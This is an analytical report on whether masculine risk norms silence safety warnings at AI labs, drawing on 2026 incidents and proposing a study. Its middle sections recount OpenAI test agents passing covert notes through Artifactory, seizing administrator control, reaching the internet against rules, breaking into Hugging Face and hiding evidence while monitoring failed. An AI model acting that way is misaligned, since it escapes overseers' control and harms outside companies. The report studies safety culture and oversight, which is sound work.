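| By early October | OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra | The company judged that the model fell short of its safety standards |

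Both pauses followed incidents. Even a reckless airline may ground its aircraft after a crash, so these pauses do not show whether anyone would have listened to a warning beforehand. The delayed release is stronger evidence of caution, because OpenAI held the model back before customers could use it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly gave the safety standard as the reason, so at least one senior person could say no to a launch and be identified with that decision.

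Caution may also have made commercial sense by then, because both companies were preparing to go public and would have to tell investors about their risks. The pauses did not end OpenAI's work on new models. It began training a significantly more powerful one on 28 August, about a month before the second pause.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in one of the summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in which OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag what the agents were doing. Knowing whether any employee had objected to running the test that way, and how colleagues had responded, would help show the company's attitude to caution, because such an objection would have been a hazard report.

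### Exit agreements and whistleblower rules

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign. He risked about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and would drop them from its exit paperwork.

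Such a contract can explain, without reference to masculinity, why people who have left or are about to leave stay silent, but not why an employee with no plans to leave would keep quiet in a meeting. The case helped produce the Right to Warn campaign, in which current and former lab employees called for companies to let staff raise risks publicly. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many dangers from AI involve nothing illegal.

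California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, closes part of that gap. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who works on speeding up models and notices a hole in a test environment may not be protected. In the European Union, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026.

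AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* complained that five of the six companies it examined did not publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI then expanded its policy, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies.

About eight months later Robinson called the same company's culture broken. As with the surgical checklist in Ontario, a good document does not guarantee that anyone listens, and neither laws nor company policies can easily stop a team from being dismissive of people who raise concerns. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though TechCrunch reported no connection between the firings and Robinson's departure. Even if the firings were justified, colleagues who know few of the facts may become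 more careful about what they say.

### Gender and researchers' views of risk

If a masculine norm made AI researchers play down danger, men might express less worry than women. The best available evidence is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 4,260 people who had written AI papers, 81 per cent of them men. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories.

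Women were twice as likely as men to mention bias in AI systems (8 per cent against 4 per cent). They also agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. The difference on bias is unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the number of categories. But women may worry more about bias because they expect it to harm them, so the difference does not necessarily mean that men are hiding a fear.

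In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that only 3 per cent of all respondents were most worried about existential risk, the possibility of AI causing an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. The share was about the same in universities and industry. Each person had to choose one main worry, so the other 97 per cent did not necessarily dismiss the danger. In a 2022 survey cited by Nolan, the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent. Someone could hold that view and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

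O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in June and July 2024, two years before the labs' models broke into other companies' systems. Only about 4 per cent of those invited gave a usable response, and 77 per cent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Researchers who worked in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. This difference might reflect a workplace norm, better knowledge of the technology or a financial interest in it.

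The survey could miss a norm that discouraged everyone in a lab from voicing fear, as could comparisons of men's and women's injury rates. The respondents also answered a university's questionnaire privately, and a man who writes there that he fears losing control of AI may never mention it to his team.

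## What the research predicts for AI labs

Research from other industries suggests that if some teams at AI labs look down on caution, their members will hold back warnings and hazards will remain as a result. This argument has three premises, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| Premise | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| In some lab teams, urging caution lowers a person's status | Untested | No well-known study has observed or surveyed such teams |
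| People who expect to lose status hold back warnings | Plausible | Men can lose standing by asking for help, but the experiments did not measure hazard reports |
| Warnings that people hold back leave hazards in place | Supported, if managers act on warnings | In the operation Bosk described, two people saw the misplaced wire and said nothing |

The argument fails if any of its three premises is false. Even if each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold would be only 34 per cent.

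### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The third premise did not hold at OpenAI in the months before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces New York Times reporting that two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the two employees, the company added no security measures.

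Other staff noticed signs of trouble later. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had begun leaving one another notes in Artifactory, a service meant only to supply them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

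On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and closed some of the gaps, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

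People saw the danger and some of them spoke up, but warnings only help if managers act on them. The executives' reply is a clear case of production pressure. Nothing known about the advice on 27 June suggests that it came from a reluctance to look timid, though it might have. The agents were taking a hacking test, so responders may have thought the hacking was expected. The Decoder cites a Reuters report that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. That workload could have left them too little time to notice hazards and report them.

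### How closely labs resemble the earlier settings

No single industry is the best comparison for an AI lab, because a different one is closest on each point.

| Point of comparison | AI labs | Closest earlier setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly outsiders, though a catastrophe would include staff | Surgery |
| How soon errors show | Small ones in days or weeks, the worst perhaps too late | The space shuttle |
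| Whether the danger is physical | Not for the engineer at work | Surgical trainees' long hours |
| Whether rank or expertise decides | Both | The two West African hospitals |
| Whether some teams award status for caution | Yes, probably in safety teams | The Point Delta oil platform |

An engineer who skips a safeguard puts other people's systems at risk, so he, like a surgeon, has little fear for his own safety to restrain him. He may be even less restrained than a surgeon, who visits the patient the next day, because he may never meet anyone he has harmed.

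OpenAI's agents posted their first note on 12 May, and the company began stopping the tests 68 days later, on 19 July. As with the shuttle's damaged seals, odd events kept happening without obvious harm. Unlike the seals, though, the agents tried to hide evidence of what they had done, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Encouraging people to speak up cannot help with hazards that the AI system has hidden from them.

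The biggest weakness in the comparison is that work in an AI lab isn't physically dangerous. The clearest evidence of a masculine norm against caution comes from men who mocked a colleague for protecting his skin or for wanting to leave a dangerous place. A lab offers little chance to show physical courage. If engineers there compete over manhood, they probably do so through long hours, speed and displays of confidence, like the surgical trainees who stayed late to look tough.

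Senior people do not always win disputes in a lab. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal messages to describe a dispute that employees won, though it was apparently about politics rather than a dangerous test. The two employees who asked for better monitoring did not succeed.

Engineers may also withhold information from people they consider less technical. In interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a systems engineer complained that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team because they did not think it was "technical enough". Technical skill may earn respect in a lab as toughness does on a rig, but it need not have anything to do with masculinity.

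Some very senior people at AI labs have publicly favoured caution. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan signed the July 2026 letter about slowing automated AI development. A lab may therefore contain both teams that honour caution and teams that mock it, much as Point Delta had both protective supervisors and New Tigers. Outsiders can also make caution look like defeat. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

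Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that traditional safety methods apply to AI, although some critics think AI is too new for them and reject comparisons with older industries. They trace earlier disasters to constant haste, bad incentives and a refusal to hear bad news. For example, the US Navy lost the submarine USS Scorpion after cutting back its overhaul to return it to service sooner. They find the same problems in technology companies.

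Kroll and colleagues caution against treating safety culture like an operating system that a company can install. They point out that studies of psychological safety and diversity have measured productivity and profit more often than safety. This is a problem for the second and third premises, because a team that talks freely may produce more without having fewer accidents.

### Predictions that separate norms from money, rank and competition

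Fear of losing shares, fear of the boss and competition between labs could all keep people quiet. To tell these causes apart from masculine risk-taking norms, researchers need situations in which the norms would lead to different results than the other causes.

| Situation | If a norm against caution causes silence | If something else does |
|---|---|---|
| Teams at one lab have the same equity terms and the same rivals | Silence varies with how each team regards caution | Money and competition predict little variation |
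| Equals meet without a manager | People still hold back | Hierarchy predicts that they speak freely |
| Employees become free to sell their shares | Little changes | Money predicts more warnings |
| A rival delays its release | Little changes | Competition predicts more requests for delay |
| A precaution costs no time or computing power | Teams that mock caution still skip it | Competition predicts that they take it |
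| A lab hires more women but rewards the same behaviour | Little changes | Men's personal traits predict more warnings as their share falls |

Comparing teams with the same equity terms is not enough, because the teams may have different managers, and hierarchy could explain why one is quieter. An engineer who joined early may also own far more shares than a recent hire on the same team. Researchers should compare people who joined at about the same time and check whether they stay quiet when the manager leaves the room.

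Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could help test whether employees withhold warnings for financial reasons. Once employees can sell their shares, they have less to lose by annoying their employer. But they can also afford to leave, and if the most worried people leave first, the number of warnings may fall even though those who stay feel freer to speak. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow the same employees before and after the sale.

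OpenAI's two-week pause in August could test the competition explanation. If fear of falling behind OpenAI kept Anthropic's staff quiet, they should have made more requests for delay during those two weeks. A rise would be ambiguous, because staff could also have been reacting to the news that OpenAI was worried about its own models. Finding no rise would be more informative and would count against the competition explanation.

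OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the beginning of October could test whether fear of losing their jobs keeps staff silent. NPR reports that Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is right, if this fear does cause silence, staff should have raised fewer internal warnings after the dismissals, even in teams that respect caution.

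The prediction about hiring women follows from the fact that a norm belongs to a group. Bayshore, the hospital that kept its punishing hours, had a higher share of women among its trainees than the hospital that cut its hours. Women who join a masculinity contest also have little room to change it. According to the NeuroLeadership Institute's *Leaders May Be Unknowingly Cultivating a ‘Masculinity Contest Culture’*, people often condemn women as overly dominant when they compete. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, says that women may find it easier to get by in roles supporting the men who are winning.

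A woman who speaks up may also be ignored. One worker interviewed by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, remembered hearing, "You guys are women. You don't understand how the space works."

Hiring more women could still make a lab safer by widening the range of hazards its staff notice. Kroll and colleagues argue that people with different backgrounds notice different hazards. But a more varied team might not be any more willing to report the hazards it notices, so researchers would need to measure noticing and reporting separately to tell whether the norm had changed.

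### A study of 40 teams

A feasible study would survey about 40 teams of ten people at two or more labs. Everyone would answer questions about masculinity contest culture, such as those Monton gave to American doctors, but worded to be about the team instead of the respondent. They would also say whether urging caution costs people respect on the team, whether they fear their manager, and how soon their next deadline is. Outside researchers would keep the answers and would not show the company any team's scores.

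Over the following six months, the researchers would collect each team's near-miss reports, such as a note that an agent had tried to leave its test environment and failed. Inspectors who had not seen the survey would check a random sample of the team's training runs and tests for a fixed list of hazards, including shared passwords, unmonitored runs and alerts that nobody followed up. The main result for each team would be the share of the hazards the inspectors found that someone had already reported.

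Counting reports alone would be misleading, because a team with few reports may have few hazards or may be keeping quiet about many. A lab can also have no reports because nobody has looked. For example, Anthropic did not find evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations until after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

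Inspectors will miss some hazards too. To check how many, a lab could plant harmless faults, such as a fake password where agents could read it, and see who reports them. Some software companies already break parts of their live systems on purpose to test how well the systems recover, a practice called chaos engineering. After the inspection, researchers should also ask team members privately which hazards they had noticed, because a hazard nobody noticed would go unreported even if everyone felt free to speak up.

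With 40 teams, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about −0.43 between contest scores and the share of hazards reported. That is already a strong correlation, and survey error means the true one would have to be stronger. If only 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers came from differences between teams, the average of ten answers from a team would have a reliability of 0.53, where 1 means no error. The true correlation would then have to be about −0.6 for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

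It would be strong evidence against the norm account if teams clearly differed in their contest scores, but high-scoring teams reported as large a share of the hazards they noticed as low-scoring teams did. However, a correlation of zero across 40 teams would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.31, which would rule out a strong effect but not a weak one. Ruling out a correlation stronger than −0.2 would take nearly 100 teams.

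If teams that look down on caution report fewer hazards but have ordinary contest scores, the labs do have a norm against caution, but it owes little to ideas about manhood. The researchers should also record the share of reported hazards that managers fix. If that share is low everywhere, more reporting would not make the labs much safer.

Even a strong correlation would not prove that the norm causes silence, because a harsh manager could create both the contest and the fear of reporting. Following people who move between teams would help separate these explanations, as it would with roofers who change crews. Moves between teams with the same manager would be the most useful.

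Labs may not want to take part. Organisational safety audits are still uncommon in AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But several proposals would give outsiders a reason to ask for access. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that developers could be required to show evidence of their safety culture or score well on independent assessments, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency conducts at nuclear facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors judge whether a lab's culture is "pathological", meaning full of blame and denial, or involves actively looking for hidden faults.

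If a lab's permission to operate depended on such a score, its staff would have a reason to give flattering answers. Researchers would learn more from a confidential study with no penalty attached.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The 2023 paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* was among the earlier calls for AI organisations to build a strong safety culture, one in which people can discuss risks without fear of retribution. The evidence for particular ways of achieving this varies a good deal.

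Leaders could admit their own errors. For example, a research director might open a review by describing a training run she should have stopped. Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano's study of heart surgery teams provides moderate evidence that leaders can get people to speak up, but not that speaking up makes anyone safer. Admitting an error also takes little effort, and Granovetter's model suggests that one admission from a respected person could prompt several others.

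Labs could also give staff the authority to stop a training run, as the Gulf oil company let workers stop work on its platforms. The evidence that this prevents accidents is weak, because the company changed many other things at the same time. The reasoning is stronger, since a warning cannot help unless somebody can act on it.

OpenAI has introduced something similar. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

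The rule reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. An engineer who pauses a run under the rule does not have to prove that the run is dangerous, and is less likely to look timid, since the rule called for the pause. But the rule starts with an automatic alert, so it does not protect someone who merely has a bad feeling about a test. False alarms could also weaken it over time. If only one alert in 50 is real, 49 of every 50 interruptions will be needless, and staff may learn to dismiss alerts as quickly as some surgical teams tick off their checklists.

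Kroll and colleagues stress that an organisation has to agree in advance which concerns will stop work, so that people do not have to win the same argument each time. OpenAI's August pause partly fits this advice. According to Fortune (2026), the company's safety policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, and it had determined that its unreleased model Astra did. However, such a commitment helps only while it remains in force, and OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the policy.

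Blame-free reporting has better evidence, at least for increasing the number of reports. Carpentry apprentices said injuries were reported much less often at sites that punished injured workers, and the nurses Edmondson studied hid fewer drug errors under supportive managers. Neither study assigned people to managers at random. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends a "just culture", which balances learning from mistakes with holding people accountable. That balance is hard to strike. Even if OpenAI fired the three researchers for a real breach of confidentiality, which a just culture might allow, colleagues who believe it was a pretext will be less willing to report problems.

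Some companies go further and pay for warnings. Interviewees in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* described bonuses for submitting documents about hazards that later came to light. A bonus might make caution more prestigious, but it could also encourage people to report many unlikely hazards.

Appointing an official critic seems less promising. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the others saw the dissent as insincere or as a formality. A *premortem* may work better because everyone takes part. The team imagines that its project has failed and lists possible reasons, so naming a danger becomes a way to look clever. That could suit a team that admires intelligence more than caution, but premortems have not yet been shown to reduce accidents.

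Researchers who study masculinity contests also recommend a stronger focus on the organisation's mission, in advice republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership. They cite an energy company whose safety programme undermined contest norms on its oil rigs. On a rig, the mission can include getting everybody home unhurt. But if a lab's staff believe they must reach advanced AI before less careful rivals do, reminding them of the mission could make it harder to ask for a delay.
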